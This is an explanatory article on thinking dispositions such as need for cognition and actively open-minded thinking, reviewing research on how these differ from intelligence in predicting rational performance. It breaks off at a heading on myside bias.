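# Thinking dispositions as a source of rational performance beyond intelligence

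## Thinking dispositions, intelligence and rational performance

A thinking disposition is a relatively stable tendency in how a person uses their intelligence, such as looking for evidence against their own view or checking an answer before giving it. Psychologists study these tendencies because people with similar intelligence test scores can reason quite differently outside the test.

Two people can have the same cognitive ability, which is what a person can do on reasoning and memory tests when told what to do and trying hard, and still reason differently at work. (Most of this research calls this ability "intelligence".) For example, two shop managers with equal ability both see sales fall in March, the month a rival opened nearby. The first blames the rival and stops there. The second has the same thought, but looks up the figures for branches with no rival near them, finds that sales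 fell there too, and drops the explanation. If a colleague had asked whether sales fell elsewhere, the first manager would have seen the point at once and found the figures just as fast. The managers differ in their disposition to check an explanation without being prompted.

In a chapter of Collis and Messick's *Intelligence and Personality* (2001), David Perkins and Shari Tishman of Harvard describe research in which a Harvard group asked 320 people, from high-school freshmen to adults long out of school, to think about public questions, such as whether a deposit on bottles would reduce litter, and then explain their reasoning. On average, people gave about a third as many considerations for the other side as for their own. Law students did no better, even though their training includes anticipating the opponent's case. People with higher IQs argued more fully for the side they preferred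 but paid no more attention to the other. In follow-up studies with secondary-school pupils, the experimenter then pressed for reasons on the other side, and the number they gave rose by 700 percent, though from a very low starting point. The pupils could clearly produce these arguments but mostly hadn't until they were asked.

### Maximal and typical performance

An intelligence test measures maximal performance, the best a person can do. Test-takers try hard because they know the score matters, and they know what each item requires, such as finishing an analogy or continuing a series. Perkins and Tishman argue that these two conditions suppress dispositions. When everyone is trying hard, a person's tendency to make an effort unprompted matters less, and when the instructions state the task, nobody has to notice that there is one. This is not a defect in a test of ability, but it means the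 score doesn't show how a person typically performs, and most judgment in life is typical performance.

Robert Sternberg (2022), in *The Intelligent Attitude*, lists ways in which practical problems differ from test items. Practical problems are ill-defined, change while a person is working on them, lack some of the necessary information, and may have no single right answer. Some items on the list, such as the fact that people solve these problems in groups, do not bear on dispositions. One that does is the lack of instructions, as when nobody told the first shop manager to test the explanation.

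### Two senses of rationality, and the Linda problem

Rational performance is how closely a person's judgments and choices match a stated standard, which may be epistemic or instrumental. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) defines beliefs as epistemically rational when they are true, and actions as instrumentally rational when they are the best means to the person's goals. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) instead defines epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. A person who weighs the evidence well may still be unlucky and hold a false belief, which would meet the second definition but not the first. Someone who feels 90 percent sure of each answer in a long run but gets only 60 percent of them right falls short epistemically. A patient who accepts an operation with "90 percent survival"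 but refuses the same operation with "10 percent mortality" falls short instrumentally, because no set of goals supports both choices.

Researchers usually test for such failures with heuristics-and-biases tasks, which are designed so that an appealing first answer conflicts with the answer the standard requires. The best known is the Linda problem, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983. Linda is described as thirty-one, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. Participants are asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

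About 85 percent of the students who saw this version chose the second option, which cannot be the more probable one. If a thousand women fit the description and twenty of them are bank tellers, at most twenty can be both bank tellers and active feminists. In general, the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Since the second factor is at most 1, the product cannot exceed the probability of A. Choosing the conjunction anyway is called the conjunction fallacy.

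An intelligence test might ask for the next number in the series 2, 6, 12, 20. The answer is 30, because the gaps grow by two, and a person who doesn't see the rule has no answer and knows it. In the Linda problem, by contrast, an answer comes to mind within seconds. The description sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit better than "bank teller", and nothing in the wording hints that a rule of probability applies. A person can therefore know the rule perfectly well and still get the problem wrong by never asking whether it is relevant. The bat-and-ball problem, a short sum with a tempting wrong answer, has the same design.

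An old objection is that people misunderstand the question. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the plain "bank teller" can sound like "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the popular choice, the conjunction, sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version that spelled out "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half of the students still preferred the conjunction. Misreading therefore seems to explain only some of the errors.

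Intelligence protects against reasoning errors less than one might expect. Stanovich and West report that in university samples the conjunction effect is "quite independent of intelligence" when researchers use a between-subjects design, in which one group judges one statement and another group judges the other. This is likely because seeing both statements together provides a clue that more intelligent students are better at using, and the between-subjects design removes it.

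### Ability, inclination and sensitivity

Whether people use what they know therefore depends on something other than ability. Many writers treated it as motivation, meaning that people could think harder but don't care to. Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, proposed a three-part analysis instead. Ability is being able to carry out the thinking. Inclination is being moved to put the effort in, whether by motivation, habit or policy. Sensitivity to occasion is noticing that the situation calls for it. The first shop manager might have noticed that the rival was only a guess and not bothered to check (a failure of inclination), or might have cared about getting it right but not noticed that there was anything to check (a failure of sensitivity). The 1993 paper used "disposition" for all three parts together. The later chapter counts only inclination and sensitivity as dispositional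 and treats ability separately, which is more useful for asking what dispositions add to ability.

To find out which part fails, Perkins and Tishman gave 64 eighth graders short stories with lapses of thinking hidden in them. In one, Mrs. Perez's employer is relocating. She says that she has no choice but to move with the company, though neither she nor her daughter much wants to. The pupils worked through three tasks:

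1. They underlined anything in the story that struck them as poor thinking and explained how to improve it. Success here takes sensitivity, inclination and ability.
2. They read that some of Mrs. Perez's friends thought she should have looked for more options while others thought she had tried hard enough, and described what their own thinking would be in her place. The experimenter has now done the noticing for them.
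3. They listed other options for Mrs. Perez. Only ability is left.

The pupils' cumulative scores rose with each task. If ability were the obstacle, the second and third tasks would have added little. By far the most common failure came at the start, when pupils did not notice the lapse. However, some of the rise would have happened anyway, because cumulative scores cannot fall and pupils who missed the lapse in the first task had two more chances to find it.

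A later experiment gets around this by giving different conditions to different pupils. It used 105 eighth graders in four groups and 30 lapses spread over eight stories. Pupils with the plain text found 40 percent of the lapses and could explain 88 percent of those they found, or 35 percent of all the lapses. Pupils who saw the lapses already underlined explained 67 percent. A crib sheet naming the kinds of lapse to look for helped other pupils explain lapses but not find them. Those with the plain text found 37 percent, while those with the underlined text correctly explained 85 percent.

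This is decent evidence that noticing is a separate bottleneck, but weaker evidence that inclination seldom matters. A school exercise that tells pupils to look for bad thinking supplies much of the motive, and the thinking they were judging belonged to a character in a story. A tired adult who has a decision to make and already favours one option may well fail because they don't try.

### What a disposition is not

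Being able to list five objections on request is a skill, while a thinking disposition shows in whether a person lists any unprompted. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whose account of open-minded thinking has shaped much of this field, made a similar distinction in 1985 between what people's capacities allow and what they do within those limits.

Rational performance also depends on knowledge, which is distinct from both intelligence and thinking dispositions. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also flags 5 percent of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most often answer 95 percent. The correct answer is about 2 percent, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and roughly 50 false ones. A careful, patient person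 who has never learned to take the base rate into account can think about the problem for ten minutes and still answer 95 percent.

A disposition is also more than a value, since many people sincerely believe that one ought to hear both sides but still interrupt others. Broad personality traits cover much more than thinking. Conscientiousness, for instance, shows in keeping appointments and tidying desks as well as in checking sums. The boundary between dispositions and personality traits is not sharp, and Perkins and Tishman describe the difference as largely one of focus. They also point out that nobody in the field takes a disposition such as open-mindedness to be a single thing. It includes beliefs and attitudes, among other things, so a value can be part of a disposition without being the whole of it.

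### The circularity worry

A thinking disposition explains nothing if the only sign of it is the good reasoning it is supposed to explain. Suppose we say that the second manager checked the other branches because she is reflective, but we know she is reflective only because she checked them. This explanation is as empty as that of Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

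Dispositions can still explain behavior. When we call a glass brittle, we are saying more than that it broke, because a materials scientist can establish brittleness from other samples and predict what the next knock will do. Similarly, to explain performance by a thinking disposition, researchers must measure the disposition separately from the performance and then test whether it predicts that performance.

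Researchers mostly measure thinking dispositions with questionnaires about people's habits and attitudes, and sometimes by watching behaviour on a different task. Sternberg notes that people filling in a questionnaire can lie, deceive themselves, or use the same rating scale in different ways. Performance tasks are often too few to give a reliable score, and what a person does on a hypothetical problem may not match what they do about a real one. For attributes such as emotional intelligence, where researchers have both kinds of measure, the two hardly correlate. A high questionnaire score is also not the same as rationality. More of a disposition is not always better, since a person who never stops collecting points of view never decides anything, and for this reason Stanovich and Toplak keep disposition scales as supplements to their rationality test.

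By this requirement, the Harvard experiments establish less than they first seem to. They show that people on average do less than they can, but the gap could be the same for everybody, in which case dispositions would not help explain why one person reasons better than another. In a further experiment with 105 students and 18 short stories, those who noticed lapses in one story tended to notice them in others, so individual differences exist at least within a single set of tasks. Perkins and Tishman reported only limited progress on establishing whether these differences last.

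### Correlation, variance explained and control

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures go together across people. At 1, the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0, high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other. In the study of public questions, IQ correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with how well people argued their own side and at about 0 with how well they argued the other side.

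Stanovich and West put the correlations between intelligence and a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in one measure a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Here that share is about 4 to 12 percent. The remainder reflects knowledge, luck and measurement error as well as thinking dispositions. Explaining variance in this statistical sense does not show that intelligence causes the differences in performance.

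To control for a variable is to ask whether two measures still go together among people who are level on a third. Suppose open-minded people reason better, but are also more intelligent. Comparing people of equal intelligence shows whether open-mindedness still makes a difference, and statistical formulas do the equivalent without having to find matched pairs. The experiment with 18 stories gives a sobering illustration. Noticing lapses correlated at 0.36 with school grades, which looks promising. But noticing also correlated at 0.72 with ability on the same stories, and that ability correlated at 0.61 with grades. The correlation between noticing and grades, controlling for ability, is then

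(0.36 − 0.72 × 0.61) / √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.61²)) ≈ −0.14,

which in a sample of 105 is hard to tell from zero. Noticing told one nothing useful about grades beyond what ability already did. A defender of dispositions can reply that grades come largely from exams, where teachers announce the task, and so are the last place to expect sensitivity to matter. That is a fair reply, and it means the outcome has to be a task that leaves room for noticing. When a disposition measure does improve a prediction that already includes intelligence, psychologists say that it has incremental validity.

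### Language models

The difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. In post-training, which covers all later training, the model learns from examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and answers graded by a program or another model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers.

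## Need for cognition

The need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a questionnaire to measure it in their 1982 paper *The need for cognition*, and it is probably still the most widely used measure of any thinking disposition. "Need" here means a taste for thinking rather than a deficiency. Someone with a low need for cognition reads only as much of a pension brochure as the decision requires, while someone with a high need may read to the end because the rules are interesting.

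### The questionnaire

Cacioppo and Petty first tested a pool of candidate statements on two groups they expected to differ, university faculty and assembly-line workers, and dropped statements that were ambiguous, irrelevant or out of line with the rest. Professors and factory workers also differ in schooling and vocabulary, so a gap between them is weak evidence that the statements capture enjoyment of thinking. The later studies are more convincing. Among 400 undergraduates, answers again varied along one main dimension and were unrelated to test anxiety. In a sample of 104 people, scores were also unrelated to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. This partly answers the worry that people lie on such questionnaires. It doesn't rule out self-deception, or the halo effects that Sternberg warns of in *The Intelligent Attitude*, where people who see themselves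 as intellectuals answer every item to match.

The original scale had 34 items, but the standard version is now the 18-item form from Cacioppo, Petty and Kao's *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (1984). UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition* lists "I prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun" as sample items. People rate each statement from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic of me). Half of the items are scored in reverse, according to Testable's guide to the scale, *NFC*, and totals run from 18 to 90. To reverse an item, the researcher subtracts the rating from 6, so a 5 for "Thinking is not my idea of fun" becomes a 1. Someone who rates every statement 5 therefore scores 54, the midpoint.

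Researchers usually report the reliability of such a scale as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how closely they agree. In its standardized form,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. If r is 0.2, two items give an alpha of 0.33, six give 0.60 and eighteen give 0.82. The original 34-item scale reached about 0.87, which is good for a questionnaire. A high alpha means that the items rank people consistently. They could still be ranking people on something else, such as how clever they like to think they are.

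### Strong and weak arguments

Cacioppo and Petty used the scale to predict how closely people attend to the arguments in a persuasive message. According to their elaboration likelihood model, people can change their minds by a central route, in which they weigh the arguments, or by a peripheral route, in which they rely on simple cues such as the speaker's apparent credibility. The central route takes more effort, so people who enjoy thinking should take it more often.

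Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this in 1983:

1. They picked out students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the need for cognition scale.
2. Each student read a case for introducing comprehensive exams for undergraduates at their university. Some students read strong arguments and others read weak ones.
3. The students rated the quality of the arguments and how far the arguments had persuaded them.

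A student who skims the text will react similarly to either version, so the gap between reactions to strong and weak arguments shows how closely students read. Students in general rated the strong arguments higher, but the gap was wider among those high in need for cognition. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary, shows the same pattern in their attitudes to the exam. This pattern is an interaction, meaning that the effect of argument strength depends on the level of need for cognition. The interaction accounted for 17 percent of the variance left over by the other effects, which is a lot for a personality measure.

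A large replication project, Many Labs 3, did not find an effect of that size when it repeated the experiment with 2,365 people at 20 sites. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. People again preferred the strong arguments, but those high in need for cognition showed no stronger preference than anyone else. The project used only six items from the scale, with an alpha of 0.67, but its organizers doubted that this alone could eliminate the effect in so large a sample.

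Petty and Cacioppo pointed to other possible flaws in the replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu then obtained the interaction with a revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, ran that procedure in nine places with 1,219 people. The interaction appeared, but its f², the ratio of the variance an effect explains to the variance left unexplained, was 0.025, about an eighth of the 1983 figure of roughly 0.20 (0.17 / 0.83). Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the 1983 study exaggerated the contrast by leaving out the middle third of scorers. Ebersole and colleagues could not confirm that the revised procedure works better than the one in Many Labs 3, so it remains unclear why the earlier attempt failed.

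The broader theory is better supported than this one experiment. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. But that prediction covers anything that makes people think harder about a message, including the situation as well as need for cognition. In an encyclopedia entry, *Need for Cognition*, G. Daniel Lassiter notes that people low in need for cognition can match the thinking of high scorers when a situation strongly calls for it, and that high scorers may put in less effort when it doesn't.

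### Intelligence and openness

People who score higher on the scale also tend to be somewhat more intelligent. In the 1982 research, need for cognition correlated positively with self-reported scores on the American College Test, a university entrance exam, and a further study repeated the finding. Testable describes the relationship with measured intelligence as only modest. Being good at thinking may lead people to enjoy it, or the reverse. Either way, when high scorers do well on a reasoning task, their intelligence may be part of the reason.

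Need for cognition also overlaps with openness to experience, one of the five broad traits in the most common model of personality. Openness includes imagination, a taste for art and novelty, and curiosity about ideas, and the overlap is mainly with the curiosity. The link is well enough known that psychologists used openness as one check when validating a six-item version of the scale, which they found worked almost as well as the longer one. Openness in this sense differs from open-mindedness about one's own opinions. In the 1982 studies, need for cognition had only a weak negative correlation with dogmatism, or closed-mindedness.

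### Framing and other judgment tasks

Research on framing effects does not clearly show whether people who enjoy thinking do better on heuristics-and-biases tasks. A framing effect occurs when a change of wording alone changes people's choices. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (Kakinohana and Pilati, 2023) describes a study of American emergency managers who chose between two plans for 100 threatened homes. Under one plan, 75 homes would certainly be destroyed. Under the other, there was a 75 percent chance that all would be destroyed and a 25 percent chance that none would. With this wording, 89 percent chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same outcomes as homes saved, 58 percent chose the certain plan.

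Studies disagree on whether need for cognition protects against biased reasoning. In a study of high-level leaders, those with a higher need for cognition were more resistant to framing and more willing to abandon a losing course after spending money on it. These were two of the four parts of a decision-making test, and need for cognition made no clear difference to the other two. Kakinohana and Pilati also cite a study in which only verbal and non-verbal intelligence predicted resistance to framing. In another study they cite, need for cognition was associated with more cognitive reflection and less belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

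Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers present the problem. As with intelligence in the Linda problem, need for cognition may help only when people see both versions together. If they see only one, people who enjoy thinking may just think harder about the 75 destroyed homes. There is also a limit to what any single trait could predict, since among the 409 Brazilians whom Kakinohana and Pilati tested on four biases, people who were more susceptible to one were not similarly susceptible to another.

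### Enjoying thought and thinking fairly

The first shop manager in the earlier example might love thinking. He could happily spend an evening working out how the rival's prices, parking and opening hours had drawn his customers away, without looking up the other branches. A person can enjoy building a case for what they already believe, and the need for cognition scale would not distinguish this manager from one who enjoys testing the explanation, because none of its items concerns looking for evidence against one's own view. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model also allows careful processing of a message to be either objective or biased.

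Political scientists have tested whether people high in need for cognition are more or less likely to follow their party. Those low in it should rely more on a party's endorsement if the endorsement is a shortcut for people who would rather not think, but those high in it should rely on it more if thinking mostly helps people defend their side. In *Selling Ourselves Short*, Bakker and Lelkes (2018) gave 883 Americans a short article about a proposed ban on food irradiation, a little-known issue. In one version Democrats supported the ban and Republicans opposed it, another reversed their positions, and a third mentioned no party. People favoured the ban more when their own party backed it, and on a 0-to-1 measure of support, this effect was 0.26 larger at the top of the 18-item need for cognition scale than at the bottom.

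That estimate is only twice its standard error, so it just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Following one's party can also be unbiased. If a party generally shares a voter's values, its position is some evidence about a policy the voter has never considered, and a thoughtful voter might reasonably use it.

In a second experiment, Bakker and Lelkes analysed the answers of 4,544 Dutch people who had watched a campaign video in which a politician proposed either admitting only highly educated immigrants or stopping all immigration from Islamic countries. People higher in need for cognition distinguished more sharply between the two policies, but only among conservatives. So people who enjoy thinking seem to make more use of the information they are given, including a policy's content and its party label.

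The measured effect depended on the length of the questionnaire in both experiments. Many political surveys include only two of the 18 items, and with those two the party effect shrank to 0.07, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Across all possible subsets of the items, a typical four-item scale recovered about three-quarters of the full effect and a nine-item scale about 90 percent. Earlier studies that found no role for need for cognition in politics may therefore have measured it too crudely.

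### Four thinking styles

If enjoying thought and thinking fairly are different things, they should separate when researchers measure both in the same people. The 4-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire, which psychologists in Canada and the United States published in 2023, was an attempt to do this. Its developers collected 265 items from 15 existing scales and kept those that correlated at least moderately with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Further studies with 1,196 people reduced the remaining 50 items to 24, which fell into four groups of six:

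- **Actively open-minded thinking** is a willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them.
- **Close-minded thinking** is a tendency to see truth as black and white.
- **Preference for intuitive thinking** is trust in hunches and gut feelings.
- **Preference for effortful thinking** is need for cognition under another name, since all six items came from that scale.

A model with four related thinking styles fitted the answers far better than one with a single scale from intuitive to analytic. Preference for effort and active open-mindedness correlated at 0.33, so they shared only about 11 percent of their variance. The table gives each style's correlations with other measures. The last two rows come from a survey of 1,090 Americans in August 2020, and the others from an earlier study of about 400 Americans.

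| Outcome | Actively open-minded | Close-minded | Intuitive | Effortful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paranormal belief | −0.36 | −0.01 | 0.37 | −0.14 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.48 | 0.18 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| Finding random buzzword sentences profound | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Self-rated empathy | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Happiness | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
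| False beliefs about COVID-19 | −0.58 | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.41 |
| Telling true from false vaccine news | 0.45 | −0.27 | −0.29 | 0.39 |

In the first four rows, preference for effort predicted almost nothing extra once the researchers controlled for the other three styles. Among people equally open-minded and equally trusting of their hunches, those who enjoyed thinking were about as likely as anyone else to believe in conspiracies. Preference for effort still helped modestly to predict the COVID-19 results, and it was the best predictor of happiness and empathy, which have little to do with accuracy. Preference for intuition stood out as a predictor of paranormal belief, and it was the only style that correlated clearly with how disgusting people found a story about a harmless taboo act. Only close-minded thinking predicted American conservatives' attitudes to vaccination, and it did so weakly.

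Some of the advantage of active open-mindedness may come from the wording of its items, several of which are about keeping a belief in the face of evidence. A religious person may answer those with their faith in mind, which would increase the overlap between the scale and the outcome. This is less of a problem for the news task, in which people judged 20 headlines, some true and some false, and active open-mindedness was still the strongest predictor. It also predicted performance on that task when the researchers controlled for CRT scores, but they did not control for intelligence.

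## Actively open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the tendency to look for alternatives and contrary evidence and weigh them fairly before reaching a conclusion. Jonathan Baron named it in the 1980s. It concerns how even-handedly people think, whereas need for cognition concerns how much they enjoy thinking. AOT predicts performance on a wide range of heuristics-and-biases tasks. However, the questionnaires that measure it long had a serious wording flaw, and they fail to predict the bias that the concept is mainly about.

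### Thinking as search and inference

Baron (1993), in *Why teach thinking?*, describes thinking as what people do to resolve doubt about what to do, believe or want. It consists of search and inference. People search for possibilities (candidate answers), evidence about them, and goals (the standards for judging possibilities). Inference means using the evidence to judge how well each possibility meets the goals. For someone buying a car, the possibilities are the cars on offer, the goals include price and reliability, and the evidence comes from magazines, test drives, dealers and friends.

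Thinking can go wrong because people search too little. A buyer who takes the first decent car may never learn that a better one was for sale nearby. But searching takes time and effort, so Baron recommends stopping when further searching would probably not be worth it.

Thinking also goes wrong when people favour an answer they already lean towards, which Baron calls myside bias. It affects search, as when liberals read mostly liberal writers and conservatives read mostly conservative ones. This does more harm because readers tend to change their beliefs as if they had read a random sample, without allowing for having picked the articles themselves. Myside bias also affects inference. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people arguments on both sides of the death penalty debate. People responded more to the evidence on their own side, so those who disagreed at the start disagreed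 more at the end.

Baron defines myside bias broadly, so the answer a person favours need not be one they welcome. A depressed person who blames themselves for every setback also shows the bias.

In Almanac's *Talk About Teaching* column, Baron sums up the remedy as thorough and fair search, fair inference and appropriate confidence. He included the word "actively" because people have to work against wishful thinking and their attachment to pet ideas, not just be willing to listen if somebody objects.

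### A standard as well as a trait

AOT is both a standard for how people ought to think and a trait, the degree to which a particular person tends to think that way. Baron connects the two by arguing that how people think depends partly on how they believe they should think. In his 1989 study, people prone to myside bias about abortion seemed to believe that good thinkers pick a side. They tended to rate one-sided thinking as better than two-sided thinking, even when it favoured the position they opposed.

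Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking consist largely of statements about what good thinking is, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Agreeing with that statement lowers the score. On the need for cognition scale, people instead describe themselves.

People who accept actively open-minded thinking (AOT) as a standard do not apply it equally everywhere, and they probably shouldn't, because searching takes time and effort. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, ran four studies in which between 108 and 166 adults judged 20 or 32 examples of thinking. In the first study, participants favoured looking for drawbacks most when a scientist was about to publish the cause of a disease, and least when someone had found a good birthday gift. Those who favoured looking for drawbacks in some examples tended to favour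 it in the others. However, scores on the general AOT scale predicted these judgments better for some examples than for others. In the first study, they predicted judgments better for examples where people thought checking was important, but in the second this pattern almost reversed.

### From the 1997 questionnaire to the 13-item scale

Stanovich and West published the first widely used AOT questionnaire in 1997. According to Stanovich and Toplak, some of its items were about reflection, such as whether spending more time on a problem makes a solution more likely. Others were about contrary evidence or delaying a conclusion ("There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues"). Stanovich and West also borrowed items from existing scales of dogmatism, black-and-white thinking and openness to experience. In 1999, Sá, West and Stanovich added nine items about revising beliefs,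 such as the statement that some beliefs are too important to give up, no matter how strong the case against them. By 2007 the scale had 41 items.

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Toplak cut the actively open-minded thinking scale to 30 items for a battery of rationality tests, mostly by removing items borrowed from other scales. Some of these, such as one about enjoying "mind-twister" puzzles, measured need for cognition more than open-minded thinking. Others had political or religious content. For example, people lost points for agreeing that we should look to religious authorities for moral decisions, but no item penalized relying on a university bioethicist. Such items made it harder for religious people and conservatives to score high, however they reasoned.

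Stanovich and Toplak's 2023 version has 13 items, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly) with no neutral option. The pair estimate its Cronbach's alpha at 0.84, using earlier data on 12 of the items. Before it appeared, other researchers had made their own short forms, usually of seven or eight items, relying heavily on the belief-revision items from 1999. That choice made sense given that Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found four separate dimensions in the 41-item scale, and only the one made up mainly of belief-revision items was notably associated with superstition or trust in alternative medicine.

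### The word "belief"

The belief-revision items turned out to be flawed too, because they concern what a person should do when evidence goes against a "belief" but don't specify which belief. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that people think of different ones. Religious people may think of their faith, while secular people might think of something trivial, such as preferring Pepsi to Coke, and readily agree that beliefs should change with the evidence. A secular person who thought of their vote against Donald Trump in 2020 might hesitate too.

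Stanovich and Toplak became suspicious because some published correlations looked too strong. In studies that used short forms of the AOT scale, scores correlated at −0.58 to −0.70 with measures of religiosity. Stanovich's group had used longer versions in more than a dozen studies and consistently found correlations of −0.25 to −0.40. Belief-revision items made up 50 to 71 percent of the short forms but only 24 to 30 percent of the longer ones.

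Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, tested the effect of wording by randomly giving 539 Americans one of two eight-item scales. One version included statements such as "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs", and the other replaced "beliefs" with "opinions". The correlation with religious belief was −0.42 for the "belief" version and −0.20 for the "opinion" version. With about 450 participants answering the religion questions, the difference between the correlations is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

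The "opinion" version predicted conspiracy and paranormal beliefs at least as well as the original "belief" version, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.22, compared with −0.20 and −0.14. This is what one would expect if the word "belief" had been adding something specific to religion. The comparison is imperfect because Pennycook and colleagues also reworded two items in other ways, and because people may be readier to change an opinion, which can be a matter of taste, than a belief about what is true. Still, AOT and religiosity seem to have a modest negative relationship that the older short forms greatly exaggerated.

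Everyone who wrote the items was secular, and Stanovich and Toplak admit that they would have noticed this problem sooner if religious people had scored as more open-minded than secular people. In the 13-item scale, they replaced the word "belief", usually with "opinion" or "something I think".

### Gathering information

A questionnaire about good thinking is of limited use unless high scorers also behave differently. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, tested whether they gather more information and make better estimates as a result. They used a seven-item AOT scale. In their first study, 183 people worked through four tasks online:

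1. Participants saw a few dozen objects of three or four kinds, such as balls of different colours, for four seconds.
2. They could look again as often as they liked, with the objects in new positions each time.
3. They judged which kind was most numerous and rated their confidence in that answer.
4. They gave a range that they were 80 percent sure contained the total number of objects.

On average, participants looked 5.7 times and picked the right kind 72 percent of the time, with 69 percent confidence. Their calibration on this judgment was therefore good, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right. Their calibration on the totals was poor, since their 80 percent ranges contained the true number only 52 percent of the time.

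People with higher AOT scores looked more often, and more often chose correctly and gave ranges that contained the true total. The effects were small, with AOT explaining about 6 percent of the variance in looking, 3 percent in correct choices and 8 percent in accurate ranges. Need for cognition and CRT scores correlated with AOT at 0.36 and 0.30, but neither predicted accuracy. When Haran and colleagues controlled for the number of looks, AOT no longer predicted correct choices and predicted accurate ranges less well. This suggests that high scorers did better at least partly because they looked more.

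In the second study, Haran and colleagues decided when participants had to stop, giving 220 people exactly two, five or eight looks at each set of objects. Correct choices rose from 61 percent with two looks to 72 percent with five, but did not rise further with eight. AOT no longer predicted accuracy. Haran and colleagues conclude that open-minded thinkers had done better in the first study because they collected more information, not because they used it better.

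That conclusion is plausible, but the contrast between the studies is weaker than it seems. The 3 percent of variance in correct choices in the first study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. The figures that Haran and colleagues report for the second study are still compatible with a correlation of about 0.11, and samples of around 200 people are too small to distinguish the two reliably. The contrast is stronger for the ranges, where the first study's correlation was about 0.28. The second study also could not test whether open-minded people weigh contrary evidence more fairly, because participants had no prior opinions about the coloured balls.

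The third study used a more realistic task. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season, with small prizes for accuracy. Before each prediction they could look up as many as ten facts, such as a team's record, recent form or injuries. In the six games that the team with the better record won, people with higher AOT scores looked up more facts, predicted more winners and were less overconfident.

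The other four games were upsets, in which the facts favored the losing team. People who looked up more facts made fewer correct predictions (a correlation of −0.50), and high AOT scorers did slightly worse than others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across all ten games, high AOT scorers' predictions were more consistent with the available evidence, so they were more rational in the sense of fitting beliefs to evidence, even where those beliefs turned out false. The task also gave them little room to do well, since always backing the team with the better record would have got six games right, and the participants' average was 5.65.

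### Setting a default answer aside

AOT also predicts performance on puzzles like the Linda problem, which supply all the information a person needs, so looking up more information cannot be the whole explanation. Stanovich and Toplak explain this by cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a line of thought separate from what one currently takes to be true. To solve the Linda problem, a person has to set aside the first answer that comes to mind and imagine other ways of seeing the question to find a better one. Setting the first answer aside can be hard even for people who know the relevant rule of probability. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the conjunction was less probable, but "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", shouting at him to read the description.

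In this account, keeping an imagined situation in mind takes cognitive ability, while the tendency to start imagining one is a disposition. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that AOT scales measure this tendency. Someone who rejects the statement "Considering too many different opinions often leads to muddled thinking" is probably more willing to look beyond their first answer.

The decoupling account is still a conjecture, based largely on what the items seem to be about. Haran and colleagues offer a simpler possibility, that high scorers search their memories for longer before they answer. To test the decoupling account, researchers would need to measure decoupling without the questionnaire. They could give people of equal ability matched problems with and without a tempting wrong answer. If AOT reflects a willingness to set such an answer aside, it should predict success mainly on the problems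 that have one. Researchers could also supply the alternative answers and tell everyone to consider each in turn. High scorers should then lose much of their advantage, since everyone would be considering alternatives. Asking people to think aloud might show whether high scorers question their first answer or just remember more before giving one.

### The failure to predict myside bias

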